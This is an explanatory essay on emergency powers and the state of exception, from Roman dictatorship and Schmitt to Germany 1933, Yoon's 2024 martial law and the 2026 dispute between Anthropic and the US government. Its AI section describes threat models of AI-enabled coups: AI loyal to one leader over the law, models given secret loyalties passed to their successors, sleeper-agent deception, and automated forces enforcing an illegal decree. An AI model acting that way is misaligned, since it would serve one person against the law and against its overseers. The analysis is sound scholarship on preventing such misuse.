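# Emergency Powers, the State of Exception and AI Power Grabs

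## The state of exception in legal and political theory

An emergency power is one that a constitution or statute gives a government only for a crisis, usually with conditions attached. It may let ministers impose a curfew, requisition property or hold suspects for longer than ordinary law allows, and it is supposed to end when the crisis does. A state of exception is a broader condition in which a government suspends the ordinary legal limits on its own conduct, citing a crisis as justification. Emergency powers can lead to a state of exception if their conditions are weak or officials ignore them, but a government can also create one without legal authority.

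Four questions help tell these cases apart. Who decides that there is an emergency? What law does the act rest on? Who can end it? And which soldiers, officials and judges would need to cooperate, by carrying it out or putting up with it?

The dictatorship of the Roman Republic gives unusually clear answers. In a moment of danger the Senate could propose a dictator, but one of the two consuls (the annual heads of government) had to name him, and a consul could not name himself. The office rested on the republic's own constitution. It ended after six months at most, with no renewal. The dictator had the power of life and death and still needed the Senate for money. Around ninety men held the office over some three hundred years, and none stayed past the limit. (Sulla and Caesar, who took the title much later, held something quite different.)

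### Schmitt: whoever decides is sovereign

The German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) developed the best-known modern theory of the exception, which starts from that Roman office but departs far from it. He wrote his main works under the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt* records, defended Hitler's killings of political opponents. Scholars still argue over whether one can separate his Weimar writings from what came after.

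Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1921) is a history of the institution. His model of commissarial dictatorship is the Roman dictator. Somebody else appoints him for a limited time to defend an existing constitution, and he may use force outside the law to do it. The commissars of early modern kings were also dictators of this sort, since they used dictatorial methods in the king's name and could not decide for themselves that an exception existed. The French Revolution produced a new type, which Schmitt calls sovereign dictatorship. The revolutionary governments used dictatorial methods to create the conditions for a new constitution, and claimed to do so in the name of the people.

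A commissarial dictator restores the old constitution, while a sovereign dictator makes a new one. It can be very hard to tell them apart during the crisis. A sovereign dictator has no formal mandate to show, because the old constitution no longer applies and the new one is not yet in force. Such a dictator can only claim to speak for the people, and there is no procedure for checking that claim.

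Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) shifts the focus from who acts in a crisis to who decides that there is one. Schmitt argues that general rules presuppose a normal situation. A law of contract is of little use in the middle of a civil war, since "there exists no norm that is applicable to chaos". But no rule can specify in advance when normality has ended, or what it will take to restore it, because nobody can foresee the details of an extreme emergency. The most a constitution can do is name who may act. Somebody must therefore decide both points without a rule that settles the answer, and must also decide when order has returned. The book's opening sentence, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", defines the sovereign as whoever makes these decisions.

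The sovereign in this sense need not hold any particular office. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Schmitt does not even require the law to recognise the sovereign; someone need only be able, in fact, to suspend the law and then act. The usual liberal precautions include time limits, lists of permitted measures, and a parliament with the power to halt emergency action, as under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. Schmitt accepted that these make the question of sovereignty less pressing but denied that they remove it.

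Schmitt's premises are hard to dispute. Rules need a setting in which people can apply them, and drafters cannot foresee everything. But the fact that nobody can spell out an emergency beforehand does not mean that the power to deal with it "must necessarily be unlimited", as he concludes. A law can forbid torture, or require that elections go ahead, without predicting the details of the next war. Keeping such a rule might prove unwise when war comes, but that is a different objection from saying that drafters cannot foresee emergencies.

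The need for a decision also does not show that one person must make it. Schmitt relies here on Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist, whom he praises for treating sovereignty as indivisible. Bodin argued that if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before setting a law aside, prince and people would rule by turns, which he thought contrary to all reason. The Roman Republic is a counterexample, since it divided the decision among senate, consul and dictator and survived about ninety dictatorships.

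The need for speed doesn't rule out review either, since a second body can examine an urgent decision after it is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues more generally that legal systems contain rules of competence, which determine who may interpret and apply the other rules. Under such rules, a court or a minister may make a final decision, even a wrong one, without being above the law. The entry adds that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the whole legal order, and it would be strange to conclude that these countries have no law.

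Schmitt's reply is that a shared decision works only as long as those who share it agree. When a president and a parliament each declare the other's orders void, one of them will prevail, and the text of the constitution may not determine which. This is a fair description of some crises, but which side prevails depends on who obeys whom. A sovereign whose view of the emergency no powerful group supported would lack the ability that makes him sovereign. The question of cooperation is therefore part of Schmitt's own theory, though he says much less about it than about the decision.

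### Agamben: the exception as normal government

Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher, accepts much of Schmitt's description but condemns what it describes. *Homo Sacer* (1995) is named after a figure in Roman law whom anyone could kill without committing murder. Notes on the book by the 16 Beaver Group, a New York artists' collective, quote its three closing theses. The first is that the original political relation is the ban, which removes a person from the law's protection but leaves him exposed to its power. The second is that the basic activity of sovereign power is to produce bare life, meaning human life without legal or political standing. The third is that the concentration camp, rather than the city, is the model for modern Western politics.

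In *State of Exception* (2003), Agamben argues that the state of exception was meant to be provisional but has become a normal technique of government, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and often without any formal declaration. He explains how it works through a phrase from French public law, *force de loi*, or "force of law". In its technical use, the phrase refers to executive decrees that are not statutes but that people must obey as if they were. In a state of exception, he argues, legal force separates completely from law. The statutes remain valid but nobody applies them, while acts that are not law carry what he calls a force of law without law.

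Agamben draws on a different Roman precedent from Schmitt's, the *iustitium*, a standstill of the law that followed when the Senate declared a tumult. No new magistrate took office, but the restrictions on the existing ones no longer applied, including the ban on putting a citizen to death without a judgment of the people. Historians have wondered whether a magistrate who killed someone during a *iustitium* could later stand trial for homicide. Agamben answers that such an act neither carries out the law nor breaks it, and he coins the word "un-executing" for it. He uses the same idea against Schmitt, who defended the exception as a temporary suspension that makes rules applicable again, which a permanent suspension cannot do.

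Agamben's main recent example is the United States' detention of foreign suspects. The Patriot Act of 26 October 2001 let the Attorney General detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but the government had to expel them or charge them with a crime within seven days. President George W. Bush's military order of 13 November 2001 allowed non-citizens suspected of terrorism to be detained indefinitely and tried by military tribunals. The Taliban fighters the United States captured in Afghanistan and held at Guantánamo Bay were neither prisoners of war nor accused persons. Agamben considers them pure detainees, outside the law and any legal control, and therefore a case of bare life.

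The example is strong, but it also exposes a weakness in the theory. Agamben tends to treat regulated emergency powers and lawlessness as the same thing. Within a few lines he moves from Adolf Eichmann's statement that the Führer's words had the force of law to present-day democracies' habit of governing by decrees that parliament ratifies later. But a parliament asked to ratify a decree can refuse. Agamben's own comparison of the two American measures depends on distinguishing regulated powers from lawlessness, since for him the November order was new because it removed the legal status that the October statute had left in place. Calling both measures simply "the exception" obscures the seven-day limit, which would have mattered a good deal to a detainee.

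The Supreme Court later held in *Rasul v. Bush* (2004) that federal courts could hear challenges from Guantánamo detainees, and in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that the Constitution guaranteed them that right. Lawyers could therefore contest the detentions and win, but they won years late, and many of the men remained at Guantánamo.

The historical part of Agamben's case is the strongest, and one can accept it without the metaphysics. *Chaos and Rules* (2003), an article by the law professor Oren Gross, collects examples of crisis arrangements that outlasted their crisis: the growth of presidential power in the Depression and the Second World War, the changes in British government around the First World War, and France's move to the Fifth Republic during the Algerian war. Gross takes this persistence as a reason to redesign emergency government, while Agamben offers no comparable design.

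### Liberal answers

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) has a chapter on the exception, so it is odd that Schmitt called the exception incommensurable with Locke's doctrine of the constitutional state. Locke gives the executive a "prerogative", which he defines as "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule", and he says it sometimes includes acting against the law. As Gross sets out, Locke argues much as Schmitt does that a legislature cannot foresee everything and may be too slow. But Locke adds a standard, by which the ruler's act is legitimate if it serves the public good and tyrannical if it serves the ruler.

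Locke assumes that the people have tacitly agreed in advance to any good use of the prerogative. If they think a ruler has abused it, no judge on earth can hear their case, and their only remedy is revolt. In terms of the four questions, the executive decides, no particular law authorizes the decision, and only revolution can end the use of the prerogative.

Gross keeps Locke's idea that officials may have to step outside the law, but places the public's consent after the act instead of before it. He argues that if the law stays rigid in an emergency, officials will break it anyway and lie about it, but if it is relaxed, it tends to stay relaxed because courts and agencies keep using the precedents. He therefore proposes leaving the law as it is. An official who believes that disaster is otherwise certain may break it, but must say so openly and then wait for the public's verdict, given directly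 or through the legislature. The public can approve through a statute granting immunity, while refusal can mean resignation, a civil suit or prison. The official cannot know the verdict beforehand, and Gross relies on that uncertainty as the deterrent.

His most instructive case is *Little v. Barreme*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1804. During hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little obeyed the order and helped capture the *Flying Fish*, a Danish vessel sailing from a French port. The Court held that the president could not authorise what the statute did not allow, and Little had to pay the damages himself. In 1807 Congress repaid him. The seizure remained illegal, but the country's representatives decided separately that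 Little should not bear the cost.

The separation is neat, but the case only partly fits Gross's proposal. Little never admitted to breaking the law, because he thought he was following lawful orders. Officials avoid the openness that Gross requires, and he concedes that it was in a private letter that Thomas Jefferson, his other hero, admitted to going beyond the Constitution over the Louisiana Purchase. Public ratification may also be easy to win. Gross observes that the public usually rallies to the executive in a crisis, and a popular leader who broke the law to act against an unpopular minority could expect ratification by a wide margin.

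The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman, replying to this kind of proposal in 2004, feared a worse outcome, in which officials who had come to treat lawlessness as a virtue would stoke the panic that excused it. He proposed instead to write emergency powers into the constitution and make them steadily harder to keep. The executive may act alone for a week, or for up to two weeks if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority can then sustain the emergency for two or three months. Each further renewal lasts two months and needs a bigger majority: 60 per cent, then 70, then 80 for every renewal after that. In a legislature of 100 seats, with every member voting and the first approval lasting two months, the requirements are as follows:

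| Stage | Votes needed | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None: the executive acts alone | None |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Third and fourth months | 60 | 41 |
| Fifth and sixth months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

A government with 55 loyal members and no allies would lose its emergency powers after about two months, and one with 75 supporters would lose them after about six. A government could not avoid this limit by letting the emergency lapse and immediately declaring a new one, because the threshold for a new declaration falls only in the same two-month steps. Ackerman also gives opposition parties the majority and the chair on the committees that oversee the emergency, with a right to see every document, because a government that needs minority votes has a strong reason to hide its mistakes.

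Poland, like Rome, sets a fixed limit on emergencies. Its constitution allows ninety days, plus a single extension of sixty. Ackerman thinks this is a mistake, because if the danger is still real on day 151, the government will carry on regardless and people will learn that the limit means nothing. Requiring a larger majority for each extension would instead let an emergency continue when almost everyone can see that it is real.

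The scheme answers Schmitt fairly directly. Nobody has to define an emergency in advance, because the scheme leaves that decision open and changes who shares in it over time. But it cannot ensure that a president obeys. A president who loses the vote at month six and keeps the detainees locked up has left the scheme, and what happens next depends on the guards. Ackerman acknowledges this limit. He designed the scheme for stable democracies that suffer occasional terrorist attacks which the state will survive.

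David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher in Toronto, worries about emergency measures that look lawful at every stage. Lawyers speak of a black hole where a statute exempts the executive from legal control or shuts out the courts. In what Dyzenhaus calls a grey hole, legal controls exist in form but are too weak to constrain the government. For example, a detainee may get a hearing before a judge under a statute but not be allowed to see the evidence, while the judge has to accept the minister's word about the danger. The government can still cite a legal basis for the detention. Dyzenhaus considers this worse than a black hole, because the procedure makes the government's actions seem more lawful than they are. He holds that the rule of law can govern an emergency, provided that judges ask for reasons and evidence and do not treat a statute as sufficient.

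Adrian Vermeule, another American law professor, takes the opposing view. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (Vermeule, 2009) argues that black and grey holes are part of the structure of American administrative law, and that extending legality far enough to remove them is impracticable. He may well be right that they can't all be removed, but that hardly means no one can control their number or depth. The seven-day limit in the Patriot Act is a small example of a legislature making one shallower.

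### Securitization: how an emergency wins acceptance

All of these writers start from the point where someone already believes, or says, that there is an emergency. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde ask how an issue gets to that point. They describe a process they call securitization, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it.

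The theory has four parts. The first is a speaker, usually someone with standing, such as a head of government or a general. The second is a threatened object that the speaker says must survive, such as the state, a nation's identity, an economy or a species. The third is an audience whose acceptance the speaker needs. The fourth is a set of extraordinary measures, which break rules that would otherwise bind. For example, a president might announce that a dock strike endangers the nation's survival and that troops must clear the ports. Until then the strike was a labour dispute, to be settled by bargaining or in the courts. In the theory's terms, the announcement alone is only a securitizing move. If parliament and the public don't accept it, the move fails and the strike remains a labour dispute.

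A securitizing move is more likely to succeed if the speaker holds authority, if the claim follows a familiar plot (a mortal threat, a point of no return, a way out), and if the danger resembles things that people already fear. The theory deliberately leaves aside whether the threat is real. To get emergency measures accepted, a government has to securitize a real invasion as much as an invented one. This makes the theory useful for describing how emergencies come about, but rather less useful to a citizen who has to decide whether to believe in one.

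It also departs from Schmitt on who decides. Schmitt's sovereign decides and the rest follow, but here the speaker makes a proposal that the audience can reject. The weak spot is that the 1998 book defines the audience only loosely, as later scholars in the field have complained. Voters, the legislature and the army may each respond differently to the same speech. In the dock strike, the president might persuade most of the country but not the officers who have to send in the troops.

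Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde usually prefer what they call desecuritization to securitization. Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining, where people can argue about it at length and change their minds.

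## Emergency decrees in Germany in 1933 and South Korea in 2024, and what AI would change

### Germany, 1933

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take the measures needed to restore public safety and order when these were seriously disturbed or endangered. To do this, he could call on the army if necessary and temporarily suspend seven listed basic rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, without delay and revoke the measures if it demanded this.

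The Reichstag had the right to end an emergency, but the president could get around this right by dissolving the Reichstag under another article of the constitution. In July 1930 the deputies voted to revoke an emergency budget decree. President Paul von Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five statutes, while Hindenburg signed around sixty emergency decrees.

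Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again two days later, with an election to follow on 5 March. So no parliament was sitting when fire gutted the Reichstag building on the night of 27 February. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, at the scene. The government blamed a Communist plot, though historians still dispute whether van der Lubbe acted alone. Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree the next day.

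The decree suspended all seven rights "until further notice": personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. It also let the national government take over the powers of any state government that failed to restore order. Police could now hold people without charge, which they called protective custody. Hermann Göring, who ran the Prussian interior ministry, had just enrolled some 50,000 stormtroopers and other nationalists as auxiliary police. In Prussia alone, police detained about 25,000 people in March and April.

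The arrests affected the vote on the Enabling Act of 23 March, which let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including ones that departed from the constitution. The bill needed two-thirds of the 647 deputies to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. All 81 Communists were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and so were 26 of the 120 Social Democrats. In all, 109 deputies were absent, and the bill passed by 444 votes to 94.

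Those 444 votes would have been enough even with every deputy present, when the bill needed 432. But the arrests made it harder for the remaining deputies to block the bill. With every deputy present, 216 votes against would have blocked it. The Communists and Social Democrats together had 201, so fifteen members of the Catholic Centre Party could have made the difference. With 109 deputies missing, blocking the bill took 180 votes. The 94 Social Democrats needed 86 more, and the Centre had only 73 seats. The Centre voted for the bill, after promises from Hitler and with stormtroopers in the corridors. Opponents might still have prevented a quorum by staying away, so before the vote the Nazis changed the rules to count deputies absent without excuse as present.

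The upper chamber, which represented the state governments, approved the bill 66 to 0. By then the national government had used the fire decree to install its own commissioners in many of the states.

The decree stayed in force because no one with the power to lift it wanted to. Hindenburg left it in place, and when he died in August 1934 Hitler took over his office. The Reichstag could in theory have demanded its revocation, but from July 1933 the Nazi Party was the only legal party. The Enabling Act had a four-year limit, so the regime had to extend it, if only as a formality. The fire decree had no expiry date, and the secret police used it to justify detentions until 1945. In Schmitt's terms, Hitler used a power designed for a commissarial dictator to rule as a sovereign one.

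### South Korea, 2024

The opposition to conservative President Yoon Suk Yeol held a large majority in the National Assembly and had used it to cut his budget and impeach his officials. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law on television, accusing his opponents of paralysing the state and promising to root out pro-North Korean forces.

A proclamation in the name of General Park An-su, the army chief, took effect at 23:00. It banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Police had begun to close the gates of the Assembly compound. Members, including the speaker, climbed the fence while a crowd gathered outside. Shortly before midnight the first helicopters landed special forces in the grounds. Around 00:30 soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where parliamentary staff delayed them with piled furniture and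 fire extinguishers. The speaker opened the session at about 00:48. Just after 01:00 all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to demand an end to martial law. The soldiers began to withdraw soon afterwards, but Yoon did not give in until about 04:30, when the Cabinet formally lifted martial law.

The members were using Article 77 of the constitution, which lets the president declare martial law in war or a comparable emergency that calls for military force. He must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, which meant 151 votes in the 300-seat Assembly. The article also lists what martial law may affect, including press freedom and the powers of the executive and the courts. The legislature is not on the list, so the ban on the Assembly's activity had no basis in the article Yoon invoked.

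Some of the people whose cooperation Yoon needed cooperated only partly. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned him during the night and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Yoon disputed this account, but the Constitutional Court accepted it. Kwak did not have his men storm the chamber. The court attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. The police did seal the gates, however, and other troops entered the offices of the election commission.

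The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. On 19 February 2026, a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty on appeal, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

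In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld one of Yoon's prison sentences, making it final. He got seven years for offences that included falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. He had also violated his ministers' right to deliberate. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026) recounts that he called eleven of them to his office just before the broadcast, and that several testified he only told them what he had decided. Nine others got no call or heard too late. In September an appeals court acquitted him of perjury about this meeting. *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the judges thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law. So even that night he seems to have wanted to keep some of the legal form.

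On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced Yoon's sentence for sending drones over North Korea from 30 years to 23. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term* (2026), the court found that he had approved the flights to provoke the North into a response that would create the conditions for martial law. No attack came, so when Yoon declared martial law on television, he had to justify it mainly by citing a quarrel with parliament. Even his own party's leader rejected the declaration that night.

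The German and Korean constitutions gave their parliaments much the same right to end an emergency. But the German president could dissolve parliament, and had done so four weeks before the Reichstag fire, while South Korea's president has no such power. In Germany tens of thousands of auxiliaries were eager to make arrests, while in Seoul some commanders stalled. Hitler could also use the fire to justify his decree. We can't tell from two cases how much each difference mattered, and in Seoul the differences were connected, because the Assembly was able to vote partly because the soldiers were slow.

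### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

Yoon attempted a self-coup, an unlawful seizure of full power by a leader who already holds office lawfully. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru succeeded at one in April 1992, when he closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. In executive aggrandizement, which is slower, an elected leader weakens the checks on the office step by step, often by legal means such as packing a court or rewriting the election rules, and there may be no single decisive order for anyone to refuse. A leader can use an emergency decree for either a self-coup or executive aggrandizement.

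In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used a statistical model and data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 to compare the risk of democratic decline with and without a state of emergency. Decline was 75 per cent more likely under an emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 4 in 100, it would be 7 in 100 in a year under emergency rule, and most such years would still pass without decline.

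The correlation does not prove that the emergencies caused the damage. War, insurgency and economic collapse can make a government declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly. A leader who already means to dismantle the checks on the office also has a reason to declare an emergency, in which case the declaration is a result of that intention. Statistical controls help with measurable crises but hardly at all with a leader's intentions. If the court is right about Yoon's drones, for example, the plan to take power came before the emergency.

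### AI in place of soldiers and officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the kind of check on power that mattered in Seoul, people's reluctance to follow illegal orders. That reluctance has limited power throughout history because even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI that could do those people's jobs would remove the need to win them over. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can run robots that replace soldiers.

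The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to insist that military systems obey presidential orders. Developers might train a system to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first when they conflict. A war scare could then lead the government to deploy it before anyone had decided.

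The second risk factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Armies and ministries could then end up using models that obey someone outside the chain of command. Researchers have built small "sleeper agent" models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, though the report, published in April 2025, describes such deception as still basic and easy to discover.

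The third risk is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials control much stronger AI than everyone else, they can use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. Such access also makes the other two risks worse, because the strongest AI is the best tool for hiding a loyalty and may be the only one that can detect it.

If Yoon had used automated forces in place of the special forces and the police, machines could have closed every gate and watched the whole fence within minutes of the end of his speech at 22:27. Nobody could have stalled them or pleaded with them. The order to clear the chamber would have gone straight to the machines, without passing through a general who might not pass it on. Only 190 members voted, so keeping forty of them out would have left 150, one short of the majority. Yoon would have needed only enough machines for one compound, not an automated army. Forethought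 makes a similar point about past coups, some of which succeeded with a few battalions because their leaders kept the other forces from intervening.

AI could also have made the decree harder to enforce. If the army had trained its machines to put the constitution above the president, they might have refused to close the gates, and more reliably than frightened conscripts would. Even if the machines had closed the gates, members could have tried to meet somewhere else. By morning Yoon would still have needed working ministries, banks and power stations, and their staff could have gone on strike unless AI had replaced them too. The outcome would depend on whose orders the machines put first, which someone would have decided long before that night, probably during procurement.

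In the report's "executive coup" scenario, which doesn't require robot soldiers, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new government agency. This gives him sole access to AI with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides. He uses the AI to watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. He then stages a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which the public blames on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers in response. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and installs a body of his own, and nobody is in a position to resist.

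Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer this scenario as an illustration and attach no probability to it. The least plausible part is probably the landslide victories, which require AI persuasion strong enough to win election after election against opponents who know it is being used. The staged attack is easier to believe after the drone case. Yoon's operation needed a defence minister, a counterintelligence chief and a drone commander, and all three became defendants alongside him. If a leader could have AI plan and carry out the attack, far fewer people would be able to testify about it.

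A real attack might be just as useful for justifying emergency powers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) that American emergency powers have had few legal limits, because courts usually defer to the president. In practice, they were limited because wars and crises ended. AI could change that by letting foreign adversaries attack critical infrastructure faster than anyone can defend it, which would produce a permanent state of heightened threat. In his example, an AI-driven attack hits the power grid, banks or water treatment, and within hours the president has invoked several emergency laws and set AI to monitor network traffic and screen payments. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the surveillance stays on, ready for the next emergency.

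The lecture offers better evidence that emergency measures outlast their crises than that AI will make the crises continuous. Rozenshtein notes that the United States already has more than forty continuing national emergencies, and that the authorisation of force passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still in use. Neither required AI. His claim about continuous crises depends on attackers keeping their lead over defenders. He asserts this without showing it, and defenders can use AI to find and close the same weaknesses. Even if he is wrong, the monitoring could last, because the system takes few people to run once it exists, which leaves few who might object to running it.

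### Exceptions that nobody declares

Dan McQuillan, a British scholar of computing and society, argued in *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015) that automated prediction can suspend people's rights without a decree. Companies and agencies collect data on everyone, search it for correlations and act on the results. Someone might lose a loan or attract police attention because she resembles people who caused trouble, although she has done nothing wrong and no court has heard her. McQuillan borrows Agamben's idea of a force of law without law, since the prediction restricts her as a legal order would but gives her no order to appeal against. Parliament also has no declared emergency that it could vote to end.

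McQuillan's article is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often this happens. Two later scandals give it some support. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm, with dual nationality among its inputs, to flag suspected fraud in childcare benefit claims. Families marked as high risk faced rigid debt collection that they could hardly contest. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing, though it relied on averaging people's annual income rather than on prediction. Official inquiries in both countries eventually condemned what had happened, so the law still applied, though too late for many of the families. That looks more like Dyzenhaus's grey hole than a space without law.

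Scott Veitch, a legal theorist in Hong Kong, makes the stronger claim in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) that autonomous AI is starting to fall outside the distinction between legal and illegal, because it is not a legal person and no sanction can deter it. But a factory boiler is not a legal person and cannot be deterred either, and courts hold its owner responsible when it explodes. Veitch would need to show that nobody can be held responsible for what an AI system does, and he supports the claim mainly with analogies.

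In *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), the ruler loses out, rather than the citizen as in McQuillan's account. Xuechen Niu starts from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on ministers and eunuchs to choose which reports they saw and to draft the replies. One chancellor, Zhao Gao, presented a deer at court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who said it was a deer. Niu thinks AI systems that select documents, summarise them and draft decisions could come to occupy the same position as those ministers and eunuchs, without anyone plotting it. Checking a draft takes more work than signing it, so officials sign. Schmitt's sovereign would then still announce the exception, but on the basis of information that somebody else's software had selected and summarised.

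Niu's data cover ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations in the main test. When a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. Taken at face value, a rise of 0.1 on an index from 0 to 1 goes with a drop of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.10). A second version of the test meets it, but with only six countries and 48 observations.

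Niu presents this as a plausibility check and concedes that the figures cannot be used to tell whether a government has fewer failures or hides them. More basically, the test doesn't measure how far any ruler or minister relies on AI, so it cannot show a decision passing from them to AI. This would matter most if a president's own AI systems assessed threats and helped determine what counts as an emergency, which Rozenshtein describes only as something that might happen soon.

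## The United States government's use of security powers against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, spent much of 2026 in dispute with the US government. In February the Pentagon threatened to force it to supply Claude on the military's terms. In March the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems, and in June the Commerce Department sent a one-page letter that led the company to switch off its two strongest models worldwide. The government declared no emergency for any of these actions, because the laws involved don't require one.

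### Which powers need a declared emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares a national emergency. A declaration lets him use special powers in other statutes, which he must name, and it lapses after a year unless he renews it. Presidents most often declare emergencies to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets them freeze property and block transactions to deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. *The Captured Exception* (2026), an essay that interprets the Anthropic dispute through Schmitt and Agamben, cites an official count showing that presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by autumn 2025, of which 46 were still in force. The oldest dates from the Tehran hostage crisis of 1979.

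Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so ending one against his wishes takes two-thirds of both houses. The 1976 Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of legislative veto in 1983, and Congress rewrote the clause two years later. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. The American rule lets 34 members out of 100 in either house keep an emergency going for decades, whereas Ackerman's scheme would let 21 out of 100 end one that had lasted six months. Many of the 46 emergencies are also sanctions programmes that few members want to end.

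Courts can still limit what a president does after declaring an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed the core of Trump's emergency tariffs but left his emergency declarations in place.

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct industry without declaring an emergency, whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would confine Title I to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April.

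Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding act, moved the date to 11 December, and Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September. The extension seems to have become law, because on 22 October he announced that he would use the DPA to raise fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November.

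Export controls have no such deadline. The statute behind them lapsed in 2001, and for seventeen years presidents kept the controls in force by renewing an emergency under IEEPA. In 2018 Congress replaced the lapsed statute with the Export Control Reform Act, which requires no emergency and does not expire. The Act also exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies in court. Two other laws allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier without an emergency declaration.

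### February: the threat to compel supply

In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company cleared to run its models on classified government networks. Its contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if Amodei did not.

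Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of Hegseth's demand depends on exactly what he was demanding. The mildest possibility was a priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's order for a product it already sells before other customers' orders. The Pentagon uses such orders regularly, including for software, and nobody doubts that they are legal. But a priority order would only have given the Pentagon Claude sooner, with the same restrictions.

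A compelled contract would have gone further. Title I lets the president make a capable company accept a contract, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government could say that Claude without the two restrictions is the same model, with the same weights (the numbers set in training), sold on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Commerce Department's own regulations let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favours the government. But presidents have hardly used that clause since the Korean War, and courts distrust claims that vague wording grants vast powers, an objection also raised against the tariffs.

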